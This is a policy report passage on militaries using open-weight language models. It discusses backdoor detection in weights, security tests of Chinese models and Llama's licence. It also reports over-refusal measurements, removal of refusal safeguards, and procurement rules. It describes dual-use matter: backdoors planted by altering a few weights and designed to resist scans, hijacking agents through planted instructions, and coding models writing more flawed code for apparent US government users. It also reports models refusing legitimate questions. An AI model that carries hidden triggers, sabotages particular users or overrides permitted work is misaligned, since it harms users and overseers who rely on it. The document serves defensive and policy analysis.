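An office that has a model's weights can search them for backdoors instead of relying on the model's answers. Reese and colleagues found that statistical analysis of weights was fast and worked best on small models, but much less well on large ones. The most successful approach in TrojAI's competitions worked backward from the model to find an input that would set off the backdoor, which takes far more computing than statistical analysis. Reese and colleagues concluded that large language models had made traditional detection methods obsolete, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

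Work published in 2026 suggests that testers can detect some backdoors with simple triggers. Microsoft's "Trigger in the Haystack" scanner looks for traces of the poisoned examples that a model has memorized. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models with planted fixed outputs and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. If an office thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has a backdoor of this kind, a clean result from a scanner that detects 88% of them lowers that to about 0.12%. With only 13 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 20%. The scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context, such as the one about fictional franchises.

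*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) goes further, with a method that finds triggers without running the model. The method ranks every token in the vocabulary using only the weights. It ranked part of the real trigger phrase first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, each with fewer than 400 million weights. Khilar set the method's rule before creating the test backdoors, which makes the result more convincing. The rule failed on eight models designed to resist it, although in each one the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places scanned.

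In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) made Microsoft's Phi-2 produce a chosen word in response to a trigger by altering about 5,600 of its 2.8 billion weights, or 0.0002%. On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position. Comparing the weights with the original's clearly revealed the changes, and checking the file's hash would also have exposed the alteration. But if the developer's official release already contains the backdoor, there is no clean original to compare it with.

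Tanveer's scanner can also work without an original. In a test of 22 models, it labeled four of the five tampered ones "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", but it also labeled all 17 clean models "suspicious". An investigator could use the "backdoored" label to decide where to look, but the scanner cleared none of the models, so an office couldn't use it to approve one. Tanveer had also refined the scanner's rules on some of the same models, so it might do worse on new ones.

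Rounding the weights to 4 bits, a form of quantization, stopped the chosen word from appearing in the tests that Tanveer scored. In the translation study, however, quantization activated the backdoor. An office therefore can't assume that quantization makes a model safer or more dangerous.

Testers who find a backdoor may still be unable to remove it. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, because the defender can't be sure that nothing remains. Later training methods have weakened some backdoors even when the defender didn't know the trigger. An office with a model-agnostic platform would usually be safer deleting the model and installing another, so being able to switch models quickly is a security benefit as well as a commercial one.

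### Tests of Chinese models

CAISI has tested several Chinese models, most of them for capability as well as security. The table gives its main findings on security and censorship. The UK's AI Security Institute took part in the Kimi K3 evaluation.

| Model | Published | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | September 2025 | As an agent, 12 times as likely as leading US models to follow an attacker's instructions; answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, against 8% for US models |
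| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese, but 7% in English |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Never hijacked by public attacks; refused most malicious cyber requests, but none of the tasks in developing software exploits |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Helped with exploits and offensive cyber operations without refusing |

The DeepSeek figures, from CAISI's first such report, are evidence of weak safeguards. The hijacking tests planted instructions in the data the agent read, and the jailbreak was a common technique, so neither involved a secret trigger. A developer that did less safety training would get the same results without intending any harm. The jailbreak result matters less to an armed force than the hijacking result, because soldiers are more likely to complain that a model refuses too much than too little, while anyone who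 can email a unit can attempt a hijacking.

Chinese origin does not necessarily make a model easy to hijack. Among later models, differences between Chinese developers seem to matter as well as the difference between countries. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tried 31 public attacks on the model, and none succeeded. GLM-5.2 also resisted automated attacks tailored to each model for longer than other open-weight models did, but not for as long as closed American ones. Kimi K3, released around the same time, offered no resistance to offensive cyber work, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

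Censorship is the one trait here that is clearly deliberate. Chinese law requires models to reflect "Core Socialist Values", so developers must train for it, but this is a public policy rather than a hidden function. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in English, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic. The model showed about a quarter as much agreement with party talking points in English as in Chinese, so an evaluator who tested only in English would have missed most of it.

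The finding closest to sabotage comes from the defense contractor Booz Allen Hamilton. In May 2026 it ran more than 2,800 coding trials on four Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6, varying who the user appeared to be. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) reports that three of the Chinese models wrote code with more security flaws when the user seemed to work for the US government. Qwen3-Coder's code had about 130% more, while Claude's code became more secure. But the fourth Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five.

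Qwen3-Coder's results might come from training to sabotage American users, or from training on politically sensitive topics that made the model less reliable whenever those topics came up. Booz Allen said its evidence did not show backdoors or deliberate insertion, and called the results a snapshot from a single experiment. An office that used Qwen3-Coder would have the flaws in its software whether or not anyone intended them.

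This doesn't show that Chinese models are free of backdoors. None of the tests CAISI lists for GLM-5.2 was designed to find one. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, using the 8-bit version that Z.ai appears to serve. An army that ran the model at 4 bits would be using a version CAISI hadn't tested.

Developers also give buyers little safety information. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 releases by nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety results for 31 (3.6%). The companies may have run other tests privately, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers.

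### A copy for the adversary to study

An American model with good test results could still be risky because anyone else can download it too. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue that militaries expose themselves to attack when they build on commercial models. Attacks developed on one model often work on others, so if the Army fine-tunes Llama, an opponent can download Llama and privately develop attacks that may well work on the Army's version. Fine-tuning and added safeguards don't reliably prevent such attacks.

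Khlaaf and colleagues also argue that nobody can trace all the data and human labor that went into a commercial model. Military and safety-critical systems normally require such traceability. Someone who contributed poisoned web pages or gave misleading ratings during training could have planted a backdoor. The argument also covers closed models, since an adversary can often buy access to them and attack them through their answers. They therefore doubt that keeping weights secret would help much.

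They propose that governments require traceability for every military AI system and consider building models solely for military use, without starting from commercial ones. They would also keep personal data out of commercial training sets, because an adversary could use models trained on it for surveillance and targeting. They concede that a military-only model would still make mistakes, and that an attacker who could see its answers might extract some of its training data.

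The traceability proposal is the stronger of the two for a chat platform. To match commercial models at general staff work, an exclusive military model would need far more text than the Army's published doctrine. Most of that text would have to come from the web, where the poisoning risk that worries Khlaaf and colleagues is greatest. An exclusive military model makes more sense for a narrow task, such as recognizing vehicles in images, for which an armed force can collect and document its own data.

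The main reply to their argument is that public weights also help defenders. Reese and colleagues report that TrojAI could begin its work on large language models only after Meta released the first LLaMA weights in early 2023. Khilar's and Tanveer's methods also need the weights. The Pentagon could inspect a closed model this way only if its developer agreed. Many outsiders can also examine a popular open model, and one of them may find a problem that the military's testers missed.

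The reply is convincing for backdoors, which a buyer is unlikely to find by chatting with the model. It is weaker for jailbreaks and hijacking, because an attacker needs only one input that works, while the defender has to block them all. With open weights, the attacker can also test as many inputs as they like on their own copy without anyone noticing. A military can reduce this advantage by limiting who can send text to its model, but not if the model has to read enemy messages or public websites.

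### Layers of defense

Reese and colleagues recommend a dedicated team to attack models before deployment, along with several independent safeguards, since none is sufficient alone. For a downloaded model, the layers could look like this:

| Defense | What it deals with | What it leaves uncovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number-only file formats and sandboxed loading | Code hidden in the model file | Template and weights |
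| Fixed, scanned versions of packages | Known flaws and unexpected updates | A new backdoor like the one in xz Utils |
| Signed files from the developer | Tampering after release | Anything done before signing |
| The developer's own chat template | Altered templates from other uploaders | Weights |
| Tests on the exact quantized version | Frequent failures, including those that quantization sets off | Rare triggers |
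| Scans of the weights | Many simple, fixed triggers | Triggers that depend on context, and designs that resist the scan |
| Few permissions, and human approval for important actions | Theft of data and unauthorized actions | Wrong answers that people believe |
| Logs and monitoring | Repeated or unusual behavior in use | The first harmful answer |

Limiting permissions works even if no one knows what the trigger is or whether there is one. On an air-gapped laptop, the shopping agent's altered template could not have sent card details anywhere.

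A wrong translation can cause harm even if the device is offline. If the screen shows a friendly patrol as hostile, a soldier may act on it within seconds. One protection would be to run a second translation model from another developer and warn the user whenever the two disagree about who is friendly. But a handheld device may not have enough memory for both models, and the check fails if both have the same flaw, for instance because one was trained on the other's outputs.

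## Who controls how a model is used once its weights are downloaded?

An armed force that runs a downloaded model has to supply its own permissions, logs and monitoring. It also decides what people may use the model for, because the developer has few ways left to restrict it. A developer can limit use through the license, by training the model to refuse certain requests, or, if it hosts the model itself, by cutting off customers who break the rules.

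| Limit | After a download | How a user can escape it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| License terms | Still bind whoever accepted them | Ignore them where the developer can't see the use or sue |
| Trained refusals | Come with the weights | Change the weights, at some cost in accuracy |
| Cutting off the service | The developer loses this power | Nothing left to escape |

Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* says Meta can't see what anyone types into a downloaded Llama or the model's output. A company that runs its model as a service can look for misuse and close accounts, though it may not explain how. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that all ten leading developers in a 2023 survey published rules on use, but only three disclosed how they enforced them.

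Cutting off access to a hosted model doesn't fully control its use either. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents on military and security uses of AI, some of which describe training local models on the outputs of American ones. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes one case in which researchers in a Chinese military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarize software code. They then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that would run entirely inside military networks. OpenAI could have closed their account, but it couldn't have shut down the new model. A provider's ability to cut off access also depends on who runs the servers. Anthropic, for example, had no technical means of shutting down Claude inside the Pentagon's classified systems.

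### Llama's ban on military use, and the exceptions

Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* incorporates a separate acceptable use policy that anyone using Llama must follow. Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits activities that "present a risk of death or bodily harm", including military uses, warfare, espionage and work with material under US arms export rules. It also prohibits weapon development, malicious code and the operation of critical infrastructure.

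The more natural reading is that this bans anything an army does, including the staff officer's maintenance summary, because the list includes "military" without qualification. That isn't certain, since the heading is about dangerous activities and summarizing a report isn't one. If the broader reading is right, Ruiz and Sell's Army center needed Meta's permission to fine-tune Llama 2 on Army doctrine, and so did CamoGPT's team if the application ran on a Llama model in its first months.

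Meta changed its position in November 2024. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, announced that US defense and national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama. Among his examples, Oracle was using Llama to combine aircraft maintenance documents for technicians, which is close to the officer's task. Scale AI was fine-tuning it to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities, which is close to what the ban seemed designed to prevent. The announcement did not distinguish between these two kinds of use.

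Meta soon extended the offer to Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. Kaplan, Clegg's successor, wrote in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* that by September 2025 it had added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union. Kaplan also wrote that Meta would consider further countries in consultation with the US government. In practice, Meta's limit on military use now depends much more on who the user is than on what the user does.

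In August 2026 the Llama 3 policy on Meta's website still banned military use, with no exception for any government, although Meta had announced exceptions in a blog post. In its FAQ, Meta tells agencies that want to use the model in a prohibited way to email a request, which it considers case by case. Some agencies may therefore hold written permission that Meta hasn't published. A unit without written permission is relying on the blog post, which Meta could withdraw more easily than a license term.

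The policies for several recent Llama versions also restrict EU-based companies' rights to use multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Kaplan's announcement doesn't mention this restriction, so a French contractor would have to ask Meta whether the military exception covers those models.

The legal right to use a model can also end after its weights are downloaded. According to ConductAtlas' *Llama Community License Agreement*, a summary from a site that tracks companies' terms, Meta can end the Llama 3 license for any breach and require the user to delete the weights immediately. The practical risk to the US Army is small because federal law generally limits copyright owners to claiming money from the US government. Meta therefore probably couldn't get a court to order the Army to delete the weights, but an allied defense ministry can't rely on that law.

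### Why Llama's license isn't an open-source license

Under an open-source license, anyone may use the work for any purpose. Meyer (2024), in *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, explains that Llama does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source because Meta withholds the training data and restricts what people may do with the model. By Meyer's count, Clegg used "open source" 13 times in his announcement, although Meta calls the license a "bespoke commercial license" in its FAQ.

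OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard license that programmers have used for two decades. The main differences are these:

| | Llama licenses | Apache 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Military use | Prohibited, with announced exceptions | Allowed |
| Very large companies | Need a separate license above 700 million monthly users | No limit |
| Training other models on the outputs | Prohibited for Llama 2 and 3; allowed with attribution since Llama 3.1 | No limit |
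| Credit | "Built with Llama" on products | Keep the notices in the files |
| Ending the license | Meta can end it for a breach | Patent rights end if the user sues over patents in the work |

The Army doesn't need an exception to use gpt-oss, so OpenAI can't withdraw one. Standard terms also suit a model-agnostic platform, because lawyers who have approved one Apache-licensed model already know the license of the next. If the terms are custom, lawyers have to read each new version.

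The Chinese military has the same rights to gpt-oss as the U.S. Army. A developer can release its next model on stricter terms. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, found that some new licenses from Chinese developers require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

### ChatBIT and the limits of enforcement

The best-known test of Llama's ban on military use came from China. In June 2024, six researchers from three institutions, two of them part of the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese military's main research body, published a paper on ChatBIT, a chatbot for military intelligence and questions about military matters. Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), which carries the Reuters report that made the paper widely known, identifies the base model as Llama 2 13B. Cheung (2024),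 in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, also calls it Llama 2 but gives the training size and publication date of Meta's first Llama. Either way, the base model was an old one with 13 billion weights.

The researchers built ChatBIT by fine-tuning Llama on about 100,000 military dialogues. They reported that it beat Vicuna-13B, another chatbot built on Llama, on scores that measure how closely an answer's wording matches a reference text. In one example, ChatBIT correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory and Vicuna didn't. These results are weak evidence of military value. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, called the training data "a drop in the ocean". Reuters could not establish whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service.

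Other Chinese papers describe similar experiments. Researchers at the state aircraft maker AVIC used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar, while a second program made the split-second adjustments. The combination raised the reward score in their simulation by 25% to 31%. Cheung concludes that work like this is improving China's defense capabilities. The papers and simulations show interest and some skill, but they don't show that China has fielded such systems.

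ChatBIT, which researchers at a Chinese military institute built on a Meta model, is evidence that a license gives a developer little control once the weights are downloaded. Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by China's military was unauthorized and broke its policy. It could have terminated the license and demanded that the researchers delete their copies, but it had no realistic way to make them comply. Cheung calls the restrictions "paper tigers". Meta also couldn't have discovered the project by monitoring its own systems. ChatBIT became publicly known because its developers published a paper, and a more discreet team might have gone unnoticed.

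The license still has some force. Lockheed Martin has lawyers, American assets and a reputation with its suppliers, so it has good reasons to get permission before building on Llama. Before November 2024, its ban on military use could have held back a careful American contractor without stopping a Chinese military laboratory.

Some members of Congress concluded that the government should control the release of weights itself. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cited ChatBIT in support of the ENFORCE Act, an export control bill. According to CNAS's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* (2024), the bill could have effectively prohibited American developers from publishing weights. Preventing publication would have limited use far more effectively than a license clause, but it would also have left CamoGPT with no new American open models to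 run.

### The Chinese military's use of DeepSeek

By 2025 the Chinese military needed American models less, because Chinese companies were publishing strong ones. IBTimes UK, summarizing a Reuters investigation, reported a dozen military purchase requests that year that named DeepSeek and one that named Alibaba's Qwen. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of such requests over six months, mostly won by private firms. They add that the military's purchasing site posts around 25,000 notices a day, so these are a tiny share.

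The requests cover a wide range of work. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe one from August 2025 for a DeepSeek system that would translate, extract key information, draft documents and analyze flight paths. CamoGPT does much of the same staff work. Other requests were to use DeepSeek in controlling groups of unmanned vehicles, in propaganda systems and in a range for practicing cyberattacks.

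In May 2025 a military laboratory asked for 16 restricted Nvidia chips for research using models it called DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B. DeepSeek made its best-known 70-billion-weight model by training Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on the outputs of its own R1 model. So the laboratory probably wanted to run a Chinese company's close derivative of the model used in CamoGPT.

Chinese buyers also seem to want replaceable models. In January 2026, one asked for servers that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), a report on the congressional investigation.

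A military's requests show what it wants to buy, which may differ from what it uses. The congressional committees did not identify a live operation involving DeepSeek, and Reuters couldn't establish whether all the products existed, according to The Jerusalem Post, which carried its investigation. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* judged in June 2025 that the military was likely using DeepSeek for intelligence, but it based this on a contractor's claim to have delivered such a system. Chinese military researchers' doubts about the models are somewhat better evidence that they have tried them. According to Cheung and Lau, some reported unstable answers and overly aggressive choices of targets.

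### Models that refuse soldiers' questions

Unlike a license, which applies to the user, refusal training affects every request, including legitimate ones. To find roadside bombs, a soldier may need to know how insurgents hide them, but a model trained for the public may treat the question as a request for help building one.

FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, measured how often models refuse military questions. They work for EdgeRunner AI, the company behind EdgeRunner 20B. US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the special forces, wrote 221 questions that soldiers might commonly ask and that a model might consider unsafe. The table shows results for some of the 34 models. The remaining responses were evasive or blank, or the model lacked the information.

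| Model | Type | Answered | Refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek R1 | Open-weight | 66.7% | 25.8% |
| EdgeRunner Medium | Military, built on Mistral Small 3.2 | 63.7% | 33.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Closed | 46.6% | 33.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open-weight | 43.9% | 52.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 38.0% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | 4.2% | 95.2% |
| EdgeRunner 20B | Military, built on gpt-oss-20b | 3.0% | 96.7% |
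| gpt-oss-20b | Open-weight | 3.0% | 97.0% |

These rates are far higher than a soldier would see in ordinary work, because the veterans chose questions likely to provoke a refusal. The large models in *WARBENCH* refused far fewer prompts. The test also counts any response without the usual refusal phrases as an answer, even if it is wrong. So the figures are more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often one will help.

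Open weights alone didn't make a model more willing to answer. OpenAI's open and closed models refused almost everything, and Meta's and Google's models fell in the middle. A model's license is also a poor guide to whether it will answer. The Apache license allows the Army to use gpt-oss for anything, but the model refused 97% of the questions. Meta's published terms ban military use, but Llama 4 Maverick answered 44%.

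Most surprisingly, EdgeRunner 20B refused these questions as often as the model it was fine-tuned from, despite its military training. Military fine-tuning evidently doesn't remove refusals unless it is designed to.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that the computing needed to do this to a recent model by the Chinese developer Zhipu costs a few thousand dollars. FitzGerald and colleagues altered EdgeRunner 20B to varying degrees and measured the effect on its other abilities. The changes in test scores below are relative to the original model's scores, so a 2% fall would take a score of 80 to 78.4.

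| Version | Sensitive questions answered | Military tests | General tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 3.0% | | |
| Moderate change | 69.5% | −2.0% | −2.3% |
| Strong change | 93.1% | −14.3% | −5.6% |
| Extreme change | 82.7% | −34.2% | −10.3% |

After the strong change, the model's score fell by 24% on questions about the C-130 transport aircraft but by about 8% on one of the combat medicine tests. FitzGerald and colleagues looked for a pattern in the new mistakes and found only that the model's reasoning was wrong more often.

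A short calculation shows how far a military should go. Suppose a fraction *s* of a unit's questions are sensitive ones like those in the test, and the model is equally accurate on both kinds when it does answer. Relative to the original's accuracy on ordinary questions, the share of useful answers is

- 1 − 0.97*s* for the original,
- 0.98 × (1 − 0.305*s*) after the moderate change,
- 0.857 × (1 − 0.069*s*) after the strong one.

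The moderate change helps if more than about 3% of the questions are sensitive, but the strong change beats it only if more than half are. The original model may well be the best choice for ordinary staff work, and even a special forces unit should probably choose the moderate version over the strong one. A refusal is also easier to handle than a mistake, because the soldier will notice it and can look elsewhere.

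FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that militaries need models whose later training never included this kind of refusal, though they would keep other safeguards, such as those against revealing personal information. Their employer sells military models. A cheaper option may be to start from a less restrictive base. EdgeRunner Medium, which was fine-tuned from a Mistral model, answered 64% of the questions without the alteration. The paper gives no result for the Mistral model itself, so the fine-tuning may explain part of that figure.

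A developer could also train a more permissive closed model for military customers. Some of the obstacles are easy to remove. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, for example, returned a blank for 13% of the questions, probably because of filters outside the model. But the developer of a closed model has to agree to each change, so the dispute over who should decide remains.

### Should a supplier be able to refuse?

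One side holds that the law and the elected government should decide how a military uses AI, because voters can remove a government but not a company's policy team, and because a commander needs to know before an operation what a tool will do. Meta's record supports this view. It banned military use, then lifted the ban without any public process, first for one government in a blog post and later for others. In the survey of ten developers, only two gave users any justification when they enforced their rules. Meta seems to accept much of the argument, since Clegg and Kaplan both wrote that countries are responsible for using AI ethically and lawfully.

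The other side sees a supplier's refusal as a useful check where the law hasn't caught up. RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, argues that open-source AI has outpaced regulation and that international bodies pay little attention to its military use. It cites Meta's change of policy as an example of stated principles appearing to give way. Anthropic made a related argument about surveillance that existing law doesn't address. Its refusal led to a public dispute and two court cases, whereas an armed force that wanted to use a downloaded model in the same way wouldn't have had to ask anyone.

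The Army, for example, used CamoGPT to search its training material for diversity-related text. Supporters could call this a lawful policy of an elected government, while opponents could call it the kind of use a supplier should question. Meta could not defend or question the search because it couldn't see it. The public learned about it from journalists.

For a military, though, open weights remove less outside monitoring than this suggests. Anthropic couldn't read the Pentagon's prompts either. A closed supplier mainly keeps bargaining power, and that power is limited, since the Pentagon replaced Claude within months and now asks every supplier to allow any lawful use. A refusal would restrain the Pentagon for longer only if most of the leading developers refused the same thing, and even then it could switch to an open model if one were good enough.

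The case for supplier limits is strongest where a use is legal but troubling and few models can support it, and weak for staff work, which dozens of models can do. A lasting check on a military that holds its own weights has to come from people with the authority to inspect it, such as legislators, courts and inspectors general. They could learn a lot from a platform's logs, which the military controls and a supplier of downloaded weights never sees.

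### Who answers for an error when there is no supplier?

Suppose the altered translation model from the earlier experiments labels a friendly patrol as hostile, and soldiers fire on it. If the base model was Llama 3, the licensee bears the risk of using it, and Meta offers no warranty on the model or its outputs, according to ConductAtlas. The licensee must also protect Meta against claims from third parties. A standard license such as Apache 2.0 wouldn't help the victims either, since it also disclaims warranties and most liability.

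That leaves the people who put the model into service:

- The official who authorized the system accepted its remaining security risks, but may not have considered mistakes in translation.
- The platform team chose the model and compressed it.
- A contractor may have fine-tuned it, and its contract may promise a certain quality.
- The commander decided that soldiers could act on its output.
- The soldier had a duty to check, but perhaps only seconds and no knowledge of the other language.

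Each party could reasonably say that another is responsible. In a 2024 message, the Marine Corps made users responsible for reviewing what CamoGPT produced. That is fair for a weekly report that someone has time to read, but much less fair for a label on a screen in combat. Cheung and Lau report that Chinese military researchers have also warned that decisions by opaque models could complicate accountability for lethal operations.

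A closed supplier may also disclaim liability, but it knows how it trained the model and can investigate a failure. A military using downloaded weights has to find the cause itself, often without the training data. If it has also altered the model to refuse less, it can't blame the developer for an answer the original would have refused to give. A military could reduce the confusion by naming, before deployment, one official who approves each version of the model for each use, and by keeping the exact file and test results the official relied on.

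## What do US procurement and security rules require of these models?

One official already has to accept the remaining security risks before any software runs on a Pentagon network. Other US rules cover where a model comes from, how the government buys it and how well it works, but most of them assume that someone is selling it. Suppose a program office downloads an open-weight model and wants to offer it to planners on SIPRNet, the secret network. It would meet the rules in roughly this order:

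| Rule | In force in December 2026? | Covers a free download on a secret network? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on DeepSeek's models | Yes | Yes |
| Supply-chain-risk statutes | Yes, once officials name a company | Partly |
| White House memo on buying AI | Yes | No |
| "Unbiased AI" contract rules | Yes | Unclear, and only through a contractor |
| Authorization to operate | Yes | Yes |
| AI security framework | Congress has ordered one | Mainly through a contractor |
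| Assessment of major AI systems | Yes, with results due by 2028 | Yes, with at least 500 users a year |
| Pentagon AI strategy | Yes, as an internal order | Yes, though it is aimed at vendors |
| Defense policy bills for fiscal 2027 | No | Some provisions would |

### The ban on DeepSeek, and models derived from Chinese ones

The office first has to check who made the model. In December 2025 Congress enacted its annual defense policy law. Section 1532, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, gave the defense secretary 30 days to order the removal of any AI "developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek" from Pentagon systems. The section also covers AI from High Flyer, DeepSeek's parent, and from companies that High Flyer owns, funds, supports or holds at least 20% of. Contractors may not use any of this AI to perform a Pentagon contract,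 so a firm writing software for the office can't use a DeepSeek coding model for that work.

For other Chinese developers, the act required only that the secretary "consider issuing" guidance to exclude their models. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes a broader ban than the statute contains, covering systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Unless the secretary has issued the optional guidance, section 1532 doesn't stop the office from downloading Kimi or Qwen. The secretary can waive the DeepSeek ban case by case, such as for research, testing or mission-critical work. Intelligence agencies are under a separate DeepSeek ban, recorded in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*.

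Section 1532 has no wording on derived models. The table shows how it would probably apply to four kinds:

| Model | Covered by the ban? |
| --- | --- |
| DeepSeek's 70-billion-weight model, made by retraining Meta's Llama | Yes, because DeepSeek developed it, although the base is American |
| An American company's fine-tuned version of a DeepSeek model | Unclear |
| Cursor's Composer 2, built on Moonshot's Kimi | No, because neither company is DeepSeek |
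| An American model trained on DeepSeek's outputs | Probably not, because it contains none of DeepSeek's weights |

The second case, a fine-tuned model, is hard to decide. The model keeps most of what DeepSeek's training put into the weights, and the ban would have little effect if a contractor could avoid it by training the model for one more day and renaming it. The term "successor artificial intelligence" doesn't settle whether the ban applies, because a successor must also be "developed by" DeepSeek.

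On the other side, Congress listed High Flyer's affiliates in detail and could have listed derived models too. Freshfields' *AI supply chain and security* calls the 2019 ban on Huawei equipment the most notable earlier example of such a prohibition. That law also covers systems in which the equipment is a "substantial or essential component", a phrase missing from section 1532. A court could reasonably accept either reading. An office can avoid the dispute by rejecting the model, and a test of descent can help it check a vendor's answer about the base model.

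Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that in November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees urged Congress to go much further and prohibit Chinese-developed models in all federal systems and contract work. Their investigation looked at Cursor's use of Kimi, so they know that American products can be built on Chinese models. But if a new law referred only to "Chinese-developed" models, it would again be unclear whether such products were covered, and the uncertainty would affect far more of them.

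### What the supply-chain-risk statutes allow

An American developer can also be barred if officials designate it a supply chain risk. Hegseth used two statutes against Anthropic. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which requires "an adversary", protects the Pentagon's national security systems. Section 4713 of title 41, which refers to "any person", covers information technology more broadly.

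Under either statute, officials can exclude a company from a contract or tell a contractor not to use it as a supplier. They must first find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Section 4713 normally also gives the company notice and 30 days to respond, but an agency can act first if the matter is urgent.

These powers apply to purchases, which don't include free downloads. If officials designated the developer of the office's model, they would have no contract with it to cancel, but they could still tell an integrator, a company hired to build and run the system, to drop the model. A related part of the 2018 law that created section 4713 allows orders to remove products from government systems, which would probably cover a downloaded model. The Pentagon's chief information officer could also order offices to stop using it, as she did with Claude.

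### Federal rules for buying AI

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025) sets the main federal rules for buying AI. This memo from the White House budget director, known as M-25-22, applies to contracts from solicitations issued since September 30, 2025. It warns agencies against "significant and costly dependencies on a single vendor" and requires contract terms that protect against lock-in, such as portable data and models, knowledge transfer, clear pricing, and government rights to "code and models produced in performance of a contract".

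That last term would fill the gap in CSIS's argument for competitive maintenance, since it could stop a vendor from tuning an open model at public expense and keeping the result. In a footnote, Vought also suggests that agencies consider whether bidders offer open-source licenses for their models. Agencies may give credit for this but don't have to.

The memo doesn't bind the office because it exempts AI "acquired for use as a component of a National Security System". By law, that term includes systems that are always protected by procedures for classified information, as SIPRNet is. If the office bought a second copy of the system to summarize maintenance reports on NIPRNet, the memo would probably apply, because the definition excludes routine logistics applications. The office could still choose to put the same terms in its classified contracts.

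Agencies must also try to buy AI "developed and produced in the United States", but Vought does not say how to treat an American model built on a foreign base model. Contracts must prohibit vendors from training publicly or commercially available models on an agency's nonpublic data without its explicit consent. Under such a term, EdgeRunner AI would have needed the Army's consent to train on CamoGPT conversations. The Army's AI center presumably gave that consent by joining the project.

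Vought told the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central buying agency, to help offices with contract terms. GSA had 100 days to plan public guides to buying AI and 200 days to build an online collection of tools, which could include standard clauses and negotiated prices. Only executive agencies can see that collection, so outsiders can't check which clauses it contains. A standard clause wouldn't help when an office downloads a model, because no vendor signs a contract.

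A second White House memo, M-26-04, followed in December 2025. It carries out President Trump's order against "woke AI" and requires language models that agencies buy to be truthful and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reported that the Pentagon's head of contracting policy had sent acquisition leaders guidance on these principles. If an answer appears to break them, the Pentagon can notify the contractor in writing, and the contractor has 15 business days to respond, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. Compliance is mandatory, but offices may adapt the template contract clauses to the risk and complexity of each purchase.

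The new clauses would give the Pentagon grounds to demand a correction if a contractor supplied a model whose answers agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points, as Kimi K2 Thinking's sometimes did in CAISI's tests. But M-26-04 exempts national security systems and only encourages agencies to apply its requirements to them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*. Harper's DefenseScoop report didn't explain how the Pentagon guidance treats secret systems.

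### Security approval and assessment

The office needs an authorization to operate whether or not it paid for the model. According to the Congressional Research Service, Section 1521 of the 2026 act requires "mandatory timelines" for the officials who grant authorizations, but only for cloud-hosted platforms, services and applications. An office that installs the model on its own server or on laptops may have to wait longer.

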